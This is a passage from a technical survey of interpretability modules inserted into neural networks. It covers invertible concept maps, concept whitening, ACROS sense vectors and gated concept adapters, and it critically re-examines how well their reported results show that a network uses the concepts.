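This formula is hard to reconcile with the reported results. The host networks were the colored-digit autoencoder mentioned earlier and a classifier trained to recognize the digit, both with activations of 64 numbers. Working backwards from the reported dimensions gives the average correlation each concept must have had, expressed as a range because of rounding.

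| Host | Concept | Dimensions | Correlation needed if scores are sums | Correlation needed if scores are averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Digit | 12 | 0.984 to 0.986 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Autoencoder | Color | 19 | 0.991 to 0.993 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Classifier | Digit | 22 | 0.995 to 0.996 | 0.66 to 0.77 |
| Classifier | Color | 11 | 0.984 to 0.986 | −0.04 to 0.12 |

Esser and colleagues probably averaged the correlations to get the scores. If they had summed them, the activations of two images that share only their color would have to be almost identical, even though the classifier is supposed to ignore color. A more believable correlation of 0.5 would give a summed score of 32 against the residual's 64, and the concept would get no dimensions. The numbers make sense if the scores are averages and the residual's score is 1.

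On that reading, the 11 dimensions for color are not evidence that the classifier represents color, because with two concepts and a residual, a concept with zero correlation would still receive about 11 of the 64 dimensions. The method also measures only linear similarity at each position. The autoencoder must store the digit to redraw it, yet its digit correlation was close to zero.

### Editing the factors

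Esser and colleagues tested the factors by exchanging them between images. They trained one autoencoder on animal faces, with a factor for the kind of animal. When they combined this factor from one picture with the residual from another, the decoded picture showed an animal of the first kind looking in the same direction as the animal in the second picture. With fashion photographs, they transferred a person's clothing and appearance to someone in a different pose. They presented example pictures as evidence, but no count of how often the exchange worked.

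For classifiers, they changed one factor in small random steps, mapped each version back to an activation and passed it to the rest of the network. The digit classifier, which was about 97% accurate, often changed its answer with changes to the digit factor but hardly responded to the color factor. A ResNet-50 trained on animal faces was insensitive to a grayscale factor but often changed its answer with changes to roundness, which suggests that it relies partly on the shape of contours.

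Esser and colleagues also tried a map trained without any pairs. They found a direction for beards by taking the average difference between the factors of faces with and without a beard. Moving along this direction added a beard to four example faces, but also changed the person's apparent gender in three of them. They attribute this to the strong correlation between beards and gender in the photographs.

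### Recovering what the host ignores

An invertible map preserves the activation, but the prefix may already have discarded much of the input. To show what is missing, Rombach and colleagues generate many images consistent with the same activation. The activation contains the information that stays constant across these images, and the prefix has discarded the rest.

They first train a separate autoencoder, whose code describes the whole image. A second invertible network splits this code into the part that the host's activation determines and a remainder v. The scales and shifts in this network's coupling blocks also depend on the host's activation. Training makes v follow a standard normal distribution whatever the activation is, so v should contain only what the activation lacks. To generate an image, they keep the activation fixed, draw a random v, run the network backwards and decode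 the result. A third invertible network, trained on pairs as before, divides the autoencoder's code into named factors so that a person can see which concepts vary.

Rombach and colleagues applied this to 20 checkpoints of SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, as it learned to recognize digits with randomly colored strokes and backgrounds. After 4,000 training steps, the activation explained 38.4% of the variance in the background-color factor and 2.6% in the digit factor. After 36,000 steps, it explained 2.8% and 36.1%, respectively. The network learned to remove the color before its last layer, although that layer could have ignored it.

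They also examined FaceNet, a face-recognition network. Deeper layers retained less information about head pose, as they should for recognizing faces. But glasses remained visible in the generated faces at every layer, and editing the glasses factor changed FaceNet's output more than editing most other factors. Rombach and colleagues conclude that FaceNet may fail to recognize people after they put on glasses.

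This method can overstate what the host ignores. Any information that the second network fails to extract from the activation ends up in v and appears to be missing from the activation. A concept that stays constant across the generated images is therefore stronger evidence of what the host keeps than a varying concept is of what it ignores.

An activation can also contain information that the suffix doesn't use. When the suffix is a single linear layer, the unused directions form its null space, and moving the activation along them leaves every class score unchanged. In the earlier two-unit example, where the suffix computed only the fur score, the wheel direction was in the null space. ResNet-50's final linear layer turns 2,048 numbers into 1,000 class scores, so its null space has at least 1,048 dimensions.

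Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Make it SING*, measured what the null space contains. They removed the null-space part of each activation and used a linear map to translate the activations before and after removal into CLIP's image space. The angle between the two translated versions shows how much the image's content changed overall. The change in their angle to the text "an image of a" followed by the class name shows how much information about the class was in the null space.

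They prefer a large first angle and a small second one, because a classifier should ignore things like background but not the features that define a class. Of the five ImageNet classifiers they compared in detail, DinoViT, a transformer first trained on unlabeled images, had the best ratio, and a ResNeXt-101 had the worst.

In another test, they started from activations for sports cars and moved within the null space toward the text "an image of a jellyfish". They chose the step size so that the translated activation turned by 40 degrees. The angle to the jellyfish text changed by 12.0 degrees for ResNet-50 and 5.0 degrees for DinoViT. The class scores stayed the same throughout.

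Class information in the null space may be harmless, because the rest of the activation may contain the same information. The translation was also trained on ordinary activations, so it may be less accurate on edited ones. As a partial check, Yadid and colleagues trained classifiers on activations without the null-space part, before and after translation. Across models, the two sets of accuracies had a correlation of 0.97, so the translation seems to preserve the information that the head uses.

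An invertible map preserves everything in an activation, including the null-space component that does not affect later layers. One of the map's factors can therefore track a concept perfectly and still have no effect on the network's output.

### Concept whitening, the linear case

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, use a much simpler map with two steps. Whitening shifts and rescales the activations so that every dimension has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two dimensions are correlated. A rotation then turns the axes so that each of the first few lines up with a named concept. The complete map is

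c = QᵀW(a − μ),

where μ is the average activation, W is the whitening matrix and Q is the rotation. W must satisfy WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, with Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations.

Suppose two units each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. After subtracting the overall average, the mean activation is (2, 1) for pictures of beds and (1, 2) for pictures of airplanes. These vectors have a cosine of 0.8, so a score based on either one would also respond to the other. Whitening stretches the space along the direction in which activations vary least, which makes the two vectors perpendicular, each with length 2.24. A rotation can then move them to (2.24, 0) and (0, 2.24), so that the first coordinate measures beds and the second measures airplanes.

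The concepts usually aren't exactly perpendicular, so Chen and colleagues search for the rotation Q that gives each concept's pictures the highest average value on the concept's assigned axis. They train the layers before and after the module for 20 batches to improve classification, with Q fixed. They then fix those layers and adjust Q using the concept pictures, with an update rule that keeps Q a rotation, and repeat both steps. The concept pictures can come from a separate dataset.

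The module replaces a batch normalization layer, a common component that standardizes each channel but doesn't remove correlations between channels. A builder can therefore replace one layer of a trained network and train for a single pass through the data. Chen and colleagues did this with four networks that classify scenes from the Places365 dataset, using three randomly chosen concepts in each run.

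| Accuracy (%) | Original | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6 | 53.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3 | 55.5 |

Because of this retraining, the module describes a changed host, unlike the network of Esser and colleagues. The map loses no information as long as the covariance matrix is invertible. With three concepts, only three axes are labeled, so the module is semi-transparent.

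Chen and colleagues measured how separate the concepts were by dividing the average cosine between pictures of different concepts by the average cosine between pictures of the same concept. The ratio was 0.94 in an ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.35 with concept whitening. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the axes have the right labels. Rotating all the activations leaves every cosine unchanged, so the ratio would be the same if Q had mapped "bed" to the airplane axis.

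The pictures with the highest values on each axis are more informative about the labels. With the module at the 16th layer of ResNet-18, the top ten pictures for each concept shown all matched its name. At the second layer, the top pictures for "airplane" mostly showed a white or gray object on a blue background, and those for "bed" had warm colors. Chen and colleagues think the early layer uses these simpler properties to approximate the concepts. But the label "airplane" would mislead a reader at that layer, because the axis detects a color pattern.

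### Why training without examples can't fix the meanings

Whitening doesn't determine the axes, because any rotation of whitened activations has the same means and variances and is still uncorrelated. Only the concept pictures give a reason to prefer one rotation over another.

Invertible networks trained without pairs have the same problem. Their loss for an activation a is

‖φ(a)‖² − log|det φ′(a)|.

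If R is a rotation, replacing φ with Rφ changes neither the length of the output nor the size of the determinant. Suppose one map puts digit and color on separate axes. Rotating its output by 45 degrees mixes the two concepts in both coordinates but leaves the loss on every input unchanged, so more training data cannot favor one map over the other.

Nonlinear maps leave even more freedom. For example, a map of two factors can turn each point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, such as 30 degrees at distance 1 and 60 degrees at distance 2. This map also preserves areas and each point's distance from the origin, so the loss stays the same. But the mixture of digit and color now differs from one input to the next, and no single rotation can undo it. Statisticians call such factors non-identifiable, because many different sets of factors are compatible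 with the same data distribution.

Realistic samples don't show that a map has found meaningful factors. Esser and colleagues trained a map without pairs, drew random factors from it and decoded them into faces. The faces scored 20.2 on a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images, where lower is better, and the best competing method they listed scored 30.3. But a rotated version of the map would generate faces from the same distribution and get the same score. Rombach and colleagues accept that one can't reliably find meaningful factors without supervision, so they train on pairs.

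Pairs remove most of this freedom because the pair loss penalizes mixing the concepts. Suppose two images share a digit but not a color, and the correct map gives them the factors (1, 1) and (0.9, −1), with the digit first. The loss terms for the second image's factors add up to 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the factors to (1.41, 0) and (−0.07, −1.34) and raises the sum to 11.3.

Rotating the axes within one factor still doesn't change the training loss. If the digit factor has 12 dimensions, a person can read or exchange all 12 together, but the third dimension may not mean anything by itself. Pairs also can't separate properties that always occur together. If all pictures of one species have the same background, the species factor can include the background. Properties for which the builder has no pairs end up arbitrarily mixed in the residual factor.

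Correlated concepts create a further conflict because the loss favors independent factors. The face photographs contain hardly any women with beards. An independent beard factor has to take the same range of values for women as for men, so it can't simply record whether a beard is visible. When Rombach and colleagues changed this factor, women's faces stayed the same. They suggest that the network learned the correct causal structure, in which gender affects beards and not the reverse, but the independence requirement alone could produce the same behavior. Either way, the factor's value for a woman's face doesn't indicate whether she has a beard.

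### When the map creates the factor

Esser and colleagues describe the factors as an equivalent representation of what the host uses. This is correct for unedited inputs, because the suffix receives the same activation. Once someone edits a factor, the result depends on both φ and the host.

The two-number example shows how this can go wrong. The map subtracts the square of the first number from the second, so the activation (1, 3) has the factors (1, 2). Suppose the suffix outputs the second number of the activation, which is 3. If a person changes the first factor from 1 to 2 and leaves the second factor at 2, the reverse map adds the square back and returns (2, 6), so the output doubles. The person would wrongly conclude that the suffix uses the first number. The output changed because the reverse map changed the second number to keep the second factor constant.

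*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a method that tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm. One of the tasks was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task determines whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

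To test for this intermediate variable, they insert an invertible map and reserve some of its output numbers for the variable. They copy these numbers from one sentence to another, map the result back and run the rest of the network. If the two sentences differ in the variable, the network should output the other name. They train only the map, so that the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. The score is the share of answers that match on new examples.

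With a flexible enough map, this score was close to 100% for untrained language models with random weights. The map also aligned the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that couldn't do the task, although less accurately than with versions of the same models with random weights. In these cases the map itself must have identified the giver and found an activation that made the later layers produce the desired name.

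Sutter and colleagues also prove that a perfect map exists for any network that solves the task and any algorithm for it, under certain assumptions. The main ones are that every layer retains enough information to identify the input and that, for every possible answer, each layer has some activation that produces it. The proof doesn't show that training can find this map from limited data. In a separate task, judging whether pairs of vectors were equal, an algorithm that copied its first input never scored much above 50% with any map they tried. They attribute this to the limited capacity of their invertible network.

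The networks of Esser's group are less exposed to this problem because they learn from activations alone, so they can't learn which activations make the suffix give a desired answer. They could still compute a concept that the host does not compute, if the activation retains enough of the input. Rombach and colleagues' flexible network recovered almost no digit information from early SqueezeNet checkpoints, which suggests that this doesn't happen automatically. A builder can check by training the same network on activations from a copy of the host with random weights. If the factors work equally well there, they are weak evidence of what the host learned.

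Another safeguard is to limit the map's complexity. On the largest language model Sutter and colleagues tested, which has 410 million parameters, rotations came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their score rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start. Success with a rotation is therefore better evidence about the host than success with a nonlinear map, but a rotation's failure is harder to interpret. In the vector task, rotations did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, while nonlinear maps did well at all three. The network may encode the variables nonlinearly at that layer, or the nonlinear map may be computing them itself, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

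## Readable modules added beside the original path

ACROS is a readable module added to a language model. It keeps the model's last activation before the output and adds a weighted sum of word meanings to it. Cruz and Aji designed it in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* (2026) after failing to make a trained model work with word meanings alone.

### Replacing the activation with word senses

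ACROS takes its readable parts from the Backpack, a type of language model introduced in *Backpack Language Models* (2023). A Backpack learns several sense vectors for each word. For "bank", one might favor "loan" as a coming word and another might favor "river". A word has the same sense vectors in every sentence, and a second network reads the sentence to decide how much weight each one gets. In the notation of *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023), the model's last activation at position i is

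oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ,

where C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense l of the word at position j, and the weight αₗᵢⱼ is never negative. The output head, a linear layer, turns this sum into a score for every possible next word. A person can therefore calculate what any sense does to any word's score. If a sense of "bank" adds 2 to the score of "loan" at full weight, it adds 0.6 at a weight of 0.3.

This restriction doesn't have to make predictions much worse. A Backpack with 170 million parameters matched the loss of an ordinary transformer with 124 million. But a Backpack has to be trained with this structure from the start, and most strong language models weren't. Cruz and Aji tried to convert an ordinary model, SmolLM2-360M, by replacing its last activation with a weighted sum of sense vectors. They tested three ways to train the converted model: continuing its normal training, training it to imitate the original,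 and training it to imitate the original while keeping the original layers and output head frozen.

| Model | Perplexity | Facts completed correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.1 | 31.6 |
| Converted, normal training | 356.9 | 7.0 |
| Converted, trained to imitate | 196.3 | 4.2 |
| The same, host frozen, 32 senses per token | 236.9 | 12.5 |
| The same, host frozen, 8 senses per token | 826.0 | 5.2 |
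| ACROS | 25.09 | 31.8 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens, so every conversion severely damaged the model.

Cruz and Aji attribute the failure to the number of dimensions the original model uses. They collected 10,000 of its last activations, each with 960 numbers, and looked for the directions along which these vary most. The top 32 directions, as many as there are senses per token, accounted for 84.9% of the variance. Reaching 95% took 287 directions, and 99% took 697.

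They acknowledge that this doesn't prove conversion impossible. The 32 directions are the same for every activation, whereas each token has its own 32 sense vectors. Suppose three words have one sense each, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Sums of these vectors can point along all three dimensions, even though each word has only one sense. Across a whole vocabulary, 32 senses per token could cover all 960 dimensions.

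The frozen version rules out damage to the host's own weights as an explanation, but a longer or different training procedure might still work. The number of senses matters, since perplexity was more than three times as high with eight as with 32. The fixed sense vectors may be another obstacle, because the host can adapt every number in its activation to the sentence, while a Backpack can only change the weights on its sense vectors.

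### How ACROS adds the senses

ACROS leaves every weight of the host unchanged. In the reported version, the prefix is the whole model up to its last activation, and the suffix is only the output head. The module works in four steps:

1. A small network turns the input vector of the token at position j into 32 sense vectors, E₁ⱼ to E₃₂ⱼ, each with 960 numbers.
2. An attention layer compares the host's activation at the current position q with those at q and all earlier positions. For each sense number k, it produces weights C_kqj that are positive and add up to 1 over those positions.
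3. The module adds up the weighted sense vectors: M_q = Σₖ Σⱼ C_kqj E_kj.
4. It multiplies the sum by a single number g, the gate, and adds the result to the host's activation B_q:

H_q = B_q + gM_q.

The frozen output head then computes the scores from H_q. The gate starts at zero, so the modified model is identical to the host at first. All positions and senses share the same gate.

Training minimizes a sum of three terms:

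L = ½ L_next + ½ · 2² · L_match + 0.005 · L_div.

L_next is the usual next-token prediction loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token. L_match is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the modified model's probabilities are from the host's. Cruz and Aji halve the scores before computing these probabilities, which makes differences between unlikely tokens count for more, and the factor 2² compensates for the smaller derivatives. L_div is the average squared cosine between a token's sense vectors. Perpendicular senses contribute nothing to it, so this term discourages the senses from all becoming the same.

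Only the first term, L_next, can move the gate away from zero. L_match is already at its minimum when the gate is zero, and L_div doesn't depend on the gate. At the start, the derivative of L_next with respect to the sense vectors is zero, because the gate multiplies their effect on the output. L_next therefore can't train the sense vectors until it has moved the gate.

The module adds 131 million trained weights to a host with 362 million. Training used 10.5 billion tokens of web text and took about 32 hours on four GPUs. The finished model takes 3% to 6% longer than the host to process a text on a GPU.

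The perplexity of 25.09 shows that adding the module does no harm, but a module that did nothing would also pass this test. The gate ended at −0.051, and Cruz and Aji report a contribution ratio of 1.7%, presumably the size of the added vector relative to the host's activation.

### Reading and steering with the senses

For the word "article", Cruz and Aji list the words closest to several of its sense vectors. Sense 6 is near "news", "newspaper" and "press", and sense 21 is near "ruling", "prosecute" and "judiciary". They tested such distinctions on 7,253 words in context, each labeled with its correct meaning in the dictionary WordNet. For each candidate meaning, they gave the model a short text such as "bank: a financial institution" and recorded how active each of the 32 senses was. They then compared this pattern of activity with the word's pattern in its sentence, and chose the meaning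 with the highest cosine similarity.

This gave a score of 64.95, slightly below the 65.2 from always choosing the first meaning in WordNet, a rule that ignores the sentence. However, WordNet generally lists common meanings first, and ACROS had no such information. The host scored 56.24 when it was used to estimate how likely each definition was, but its ordinary activations came within 1.2 points of ACROS when used with the same matching method. Systems trained on labeled meanings reached 79.0.

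The test shows that the senses contain information about meaning, but not that the output head uses it. Cruz and Aji scale each pattern to length 1 before comparing it, so multiplying all the activity by a smaller gate would not change the score.

They tested use with an intervention on 5,161 cases from CoInCo, a collection in which people suggested substitutes for words in context. The model reads a sentence and then a prompt such as "A context-appropriate substitute for article is". Cruz and Aji increase the contribution of one sense of the target word by 20% and measure the change in the probability of the human substitutes, weighted by how many people suggested each. For a boost b, here 1.2, the activation changes by

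g(b − 1) C_kqj E_kj.

| How the sense was chosen | Average change in log probability | Cases with an increase (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the human answers | +0.00164 | 100.0 |
| Based on the model's own top answers | +0.00111 | 89.8 |
| At random | −0.00001 | 50.6 |

The success rates are high, but the effects are tiny. An increase of 0.00164 in log probability multiplies the probability by 1.0016, which would raise a combined probability of 10% for the human substitutes to 10.016%. In the example for "charge", the probability of "expense" rose by 0.0028 percentage points. If the effect kept growing in proportion to the change, doubling the substitutes' probability would require multiplying the sense's contribution by about 85. Removing the sense would change the probability by less than 1%.

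The 100% in the first row is also weak evidence. A random sense raises the probability about half the time, so the best of 32 will almost always raise it. The second row is better evidence because its method doesn't use the human answers. It shows that one can predict the direction of a sense's effect, but not that the sense has the meaning its nearest words suggest.

The negative gate makes those words harder to interpret. Boosting a sense moves the activation away from that sense's vector and lowers the scores of words whose output vectors point in the same direction. SmolLM2 uses the same vectors for words at its input and output. If Cruz and Aji found the nearest words by comparing senses with these vectors, sense 6 of "article" makes "news" and "press" less likely.

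The method transfers to other hosts of similar size, with word-meaning scores of 64.99 on Pythia-410M and 64.46 on OPT-350M. Cruz and Aji also adapted ACROS from English to Indonesian, Estonian, Swahili and Turkish, using pairs of translated sentences. Perplexity in these languages fell to 7.9, compared with 79.3 for the converted Backpack after the same kind of training. A fairer comparison would be with the original SmolLM2 after the same training. Without it, one can't tell how much the senses contributed.

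### Gated Concept Adapters

*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) also lets each layer of the host pass its full activation to the next, but it attaches readable modules to many layers and gives the final classifier only the concepts from these modules. The modules therefore form a bottleneck before the answer, even though they sit beside the original path within the host.

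For text classification, an adapter reads each token's activation h at its layer, compresses it to a few numbers and turns these into raw concept values:

c_raw = W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A second formula computes a gate between 0 and 1 for every concept at every token, and the adapter multiplies each raw value by its gate. A raw value of 2 with a gate of 0.1 becomes 0.2. The adapter then combines the tokens into one weighted average per concept. With RoBERTa, a language model with 12 layers, and 56 concepts per layer, this gives 672 concept values for a text.

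The classifier weights each layer separately for each label, then takes a weighted sum of the concepts. A concept's contribution to a label is the product of the layer's weight, the concept's value, and the classifier's weight. For example, 0.3 × (−2) × (−1.5) = 0.9, so a concept with a negative value can support a label.

Ranjbar and colleagues train the modules without concept labels. In addition to the task loss, they penalize large concept values, open gates, evidence spread over many concepts and correlations between concepts. In the main version, they train the host, adapters and classifier together. In another, they first train the host on the task as usual, then freeze it and train only the adapters and classifier. For a harder test, predicting a missing verb from the full vocabulary, they read concepts from the last 12 layers of Qwen2-7B and train the last eight layers, the adapters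 and the output head.

| Task and measure | Ordinary host (%) | Trained together (%) | Adapters on a frozen, task-trained host (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 emotions, average F1 | 52.3 | 45.9 | 50.9 |
| News topics, accuracy | 94.8 | 94.4 | 95.1 |
| Toxic comments, F1 | 71.6 | 70.8 | – |
| Missing verb, accuracy | 52.7 | 50.8 | – |

F1 is high only if a model finds most instances of a label and most of its detections are correct. On emotions, the jointly trained version lost the most on rare labels, an average of 12.4 points for those with fewer than 100 test examples. The version with a frozen host that had never been trained for the task did even worse, with an average F1 of 38.0%.

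To test whether the classifier uses the concepts, Ranjbar and colleagues set the ten concepts that most supported a label to zero. For emotions, the label's probability fell by 0.283 on average, compared with 0.001 for ten random concepts. This is little evidence that the concepts are meaningful, because the classifier has no other input and the method picks the concepts by their actual contributions. On this task, the gap was even larger for adapters trained without any of the concept penalties. The penalties did raise the ten largest concept values' share of the total on emotions from 7% to 13%, but a list of ten still omits most of the activity. For toxic comments, the ten largest made up 96%.

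Ranjbar and colleagues name each concept after training. They collect the phrases and examples that activate it most, and the phrases that push it in the opposite direction. Two language models then propose names, and a third chooses between them. Automated auditors judged whether 100 names per task matched the collected evidence, and 65% of the names were fully accepted by a majority of the audits. One rejected name was "Politics", for a concept whose evidence included "knee", "Champions League" and "Manchester United". The audit didn't test whether a name predicts the concept's activity on new texts, a test that Stammer and colleagues did run on their concept names.

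Concepts without reliable names can still be useful for editing a model. To make the toxicity model less sensitive to mentions of identity groups, Ranjbar and colleagues trained only a multiplier for each concept and label and a small correction to each label's score. The average change in toxicity score from swapping one identity word for another fell from 0.45 to 0.24. F1 for toxicity dropped by about one point, and the error in the model's stated confidence rose from 0.279 to 0.315.

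### Why a network may ignore the addition

The main objection to adding a readable module beside the original path is that the later layers may not use it, since they still receive the original activation. A classifier that receives only concepts, by contrast, has to use them. A trained host already predicts well, so the module can lower the loss only by supplying something the host lacks. ACROS has little opportunity to do this because its training text comes from the same corpus as SmolLM2's.

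The results with a larger host support the objection. On SmolLM2-1.7B, the gate ended closer to zero, at −0.018, and the average steering effect fell by almost half, to 0.00089. Cruz and Aji suggest that the stronger model needs less from the side path. Increasing the penalty on similar senses tenfold didn't restore the word-meaning score. They propose adding a training term that rewards a larger gate.

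However, a network can have an open gate and still make no use of what passes through it. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, found this in a model that rates pain in sheep from photographs of their faces. Veterinary researchers have a standard scale for this, with descriptions such as "ears rotated backward". The model encodes each visible eye, ear or nose as a vector h. It also compares h with four descriptions for that part of the face and averages their text vectors, giving more weight to those that match better. With u for this average and γ for a gate between 0 and 1 for each number, the result is

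z = h + γ ⊙ u,

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Most of the image network was trainable too, so later layers could have learned to use the descriptions.

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán expected the gate to close if the descriptions were useless. It stayed partly open, with an average value of 0.411, and the model produced tidy maps of which descriptions it had used. But removing a description changed the score of the predicted pain level by only about 0.0001, when scores were typically between 1 and 10. The description with the largest effect agreed with the prediction about whether the animal was in pain for only 28 of 86 face regions.

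The four descriptions each had a weight of about 0.25, whatever the image showed. Their average was therefore nearly the same vector for every eye, and likewise for every ear and every nose. The network has little reason to close a gate that admits a constant vector, because later layers can compensate for it. If the next layer computes Wz + b and the module always adds v, then

W(h + v) + b = Wh + (Wv + b).

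Changing the constant b to b − Wv cancels the addition completely.

They also trained the model without the descriptions. Agreement with the correct pain level, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.578 to 0.595 in their table, although their text reports a drop of 0.010. Either difference is small compared with the standard deviation between test runs, which was about 0.08.

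### Tests that reveal an unused module

The gate's value g is a poor measure of the module's contribution because it depends on the scale of the module's output M. Making M ten times larger and g ten times smaller leaves the added vector gM unchanged. A better measure is the size of gM relative to the original activation, which the contribution ratio for ACROS appears to measure.

Besides being large, the added vector has to vary from one input to another, since a constant vector like the one in the sheep model could also be large. If a module adds (0.40, 0.20) for one image and (0.41, 0.20) for the next, almost all of the addition is constant. One can check this by computing the variance of the added vector across many inputs, separately for each type of input, such as eyes and ears.

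An intervention then shows whether the variation matters. The simplest is closing the gate. For ACROS this restores the host exactly, so the difference in perplexity between the two models, which Cruz and Aji give as 0.05, is the side path's whole effect on perplexity. When the suffix has been trained along with the module, closing the gate can mislead, because the suffix may have come to rely on a constant in the added vector that carries no information about the input. Replacing the added vector with its average over many inputs avoids this problem. If the answers stay the same, the network isn't using the module's information about the particular input. Swapping the added vectors of two inputs is a similar test.

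Removing one concept at a time tests only the effect of that concept. In the sheep model, removing one of four equally weighted descriptions leaves the average of the other three. If the four text vectors are similar, this average barely changes, even if the network relies on the side path as a whole. This test should therefore be paired with one that replaces the entire addition. Training a new model without the module can help measure how much the module adds to accuracy, but the new model may learn another way to do what the module did.

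### Forcing the network to use the module

Bottlenecks with an extra, unexplained path, such as the hybrid of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, have the same problem in reverse, since the network may underuse the concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) calls these "concept sidechannel models". *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) proposes measuring this underuse by intervening on the concepts and the extra path separately.

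One remedy, from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is to switch off the whole extra path at random during training. The model must then sometimes predict from the concepts alone, and a user can also switch the path off after training. The equivalent for a readable module would be to withhold the original activation at random. The failed Backpack conversions suggest that this would work badly for a language model, since the senses alone predicted poorly.

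In their second model, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán removed the original path. The model scores eight clinically named states of the eyes, ears and nose, and a linear classifier predicts pain from these scores alone. Kappa was 0.524, compared with 0.609 for a plain image network without descriptions. They trained the scores on labels for each part of the face. Without these labels, kappa was almost unchanged at 0.528, but the accuracy of the named states fell from 80.1% to 10.9%, so the classifier was predicting pain from scores whose names were mostly wrong.

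Even with labels, the names were unreliable for rare states. Only 9.1% of the labeled ears were rotated, yet the model found 52.5% of rotated ears, so it had learned something about that state. But the most severe nose shape occurred only once in the dataset. In the twelve test images that Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán examined closely, the model reported this shape for six of eleven noses, all of which were relaxed, and counted it as evidence against pain.

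## Frozen and retrained hosts: which network the module describes

ACROS leaves every weight of its host unchanged, but most inserted modules need further training of the host to work well. That training changes the network under study, so conclusions about the original network depend on which weights stayed fixed. If a builder retrains the suffix h into h′, the modified network computes h′(T(g(x))). Intervening on the module's scores then shows how h′ responds, and the original h may respond differently.

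The table sorts the modules described so far by this criterion and adds Steerling-8B, a language model trained with a module in place from the start.

| Change to the host | Examples | Activations that the scores describe | Suffix that an intervention tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Invertible maps, ACROS | Original | Original |
| New suffix | Concept Layers, narrow layers | Original | New |
| New prefix and suffix | Codebook features, concept whitening | New | New |
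| Module present from the start | Steerling-8B | No earlier network exists | No earlier network exists |

When the host is fully frozen, conclusions from the scores and from interventions apply to the original network. The problems described earlier remain, such as a flexible map that computes a concept by itself. If the module also discards information, the drop in accuracy shows how much worse the original suffix performs without that information. This drop can be large, as it was for the codebook model of Tamkin and colleagues.

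If only the suffix changes, the scores still show what information the original network had at that layer, but interventions no longer show what it did with that information. Post-hoc concept bottlenecks are an extreme case, because a new linear head replaces the whole suffix.

Once the prefix changes too, even the scores describe a new network, which may compute concepts that the original did not. A builder also can't simply move the new layers back into the original host. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar transplant between two text encoders, one trained to fill in masked words and the other also trained for a time to predict the next word. Copying the low layers of the next-word model into the fill-in model gave worse representations than either model alone, because the later layers had adapted to different low layers.

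### Why a Concept Layer needs a frozen prefix

Bidusa and Markovitch freeze the prefix because it produced the concept vectors, which in the earlier example were (1, 0, 0) for "trade" and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "economy". Suppose further training swapped the first two coordinates of every activation, and the suffix learned to swap them back. The network would give the same answers, but the text "trade" would now produce the activation (0, 1, 0), which scores 0 for trade and 0.8 for economy. Accuracy wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the module would still pass on both coordinates.

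Recomputing the concept vectors after training would correct the scores. But the new vectors would usually preserve a different part of the activation, so the suffix would need retraining as well.

In the version with two Concept Layers, the first module goes after the fourth of the host's six layers, and layers five and six are then retrained. The second module goes after the retrained layer five. The first module's scores therefore describe the original network's activations, while the second's describe those of the modified network.

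### Matching the original suffix layer by layer

The method that Bidusa and Markovitch call welding is a form of feature-based distillation. Both networks process the same text. If hₗ(a) is the vector at layer l of the original suffix, training reduces the total distance

Σₗ distance(hₗ(a), h′ₗ(T(a))).

Ordinary distillation compares only the final outputs. Adding a target at every layer specifies directly what each layer should produce, and encourages the new suffix to follow the same intermediate steps as the old one. The method needs no task labels, but it needs the original network's internal vectors, either computed during training or stored in advance.

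With a single Concept Layer after layer five of six, only the last layer remained to retrain, and only its output had to be matched. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how well the method works across a long suffix. The two-layer version retrained only one more layer. Bidusa and Markovitch plan to try larger generative models, where a module in the middle would leave many layers to adapt.

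### How retraining can hide lost information

Suppose the original suffix in the trade example classifies a review as positive when the activation's third coordinate is above zero. The Concept Layer sets this coordinate to zero for every review, so a frozen suffix gives every review the same answer. But if the first coordinate has the same sign as the third in 95% of reviews, a retrained suffix can use the first coordinate instead and match the original suffix's answer on those reviews.

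That looks like a small loss, even though the module discarded everything the original suffix used. Interventions would also mislead, because changing the trade score, which depends only on the first coordinate, could reverse the new network's answer even though the original network ignored that coordinate.

A retrained suffix can use a substitute for the missing information but can't restore it. The original suffix classifies a review with activation (2, 1, 2) as positive and one with (2, 1, −5) as negative. Any new suffix must classify both the same way, because it receives (2, 1, 0) for each.

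Some of what retraining repairs is harmless. If the third coordinate were always 5, it would carry no information about the input, yet a frozen suffix might fail when it received 0 instead. To separate this from a real loss, a builder can fill in the discarded part with its average before retraining anything:

T(a) = M†Ma + (I − M†M)μ,

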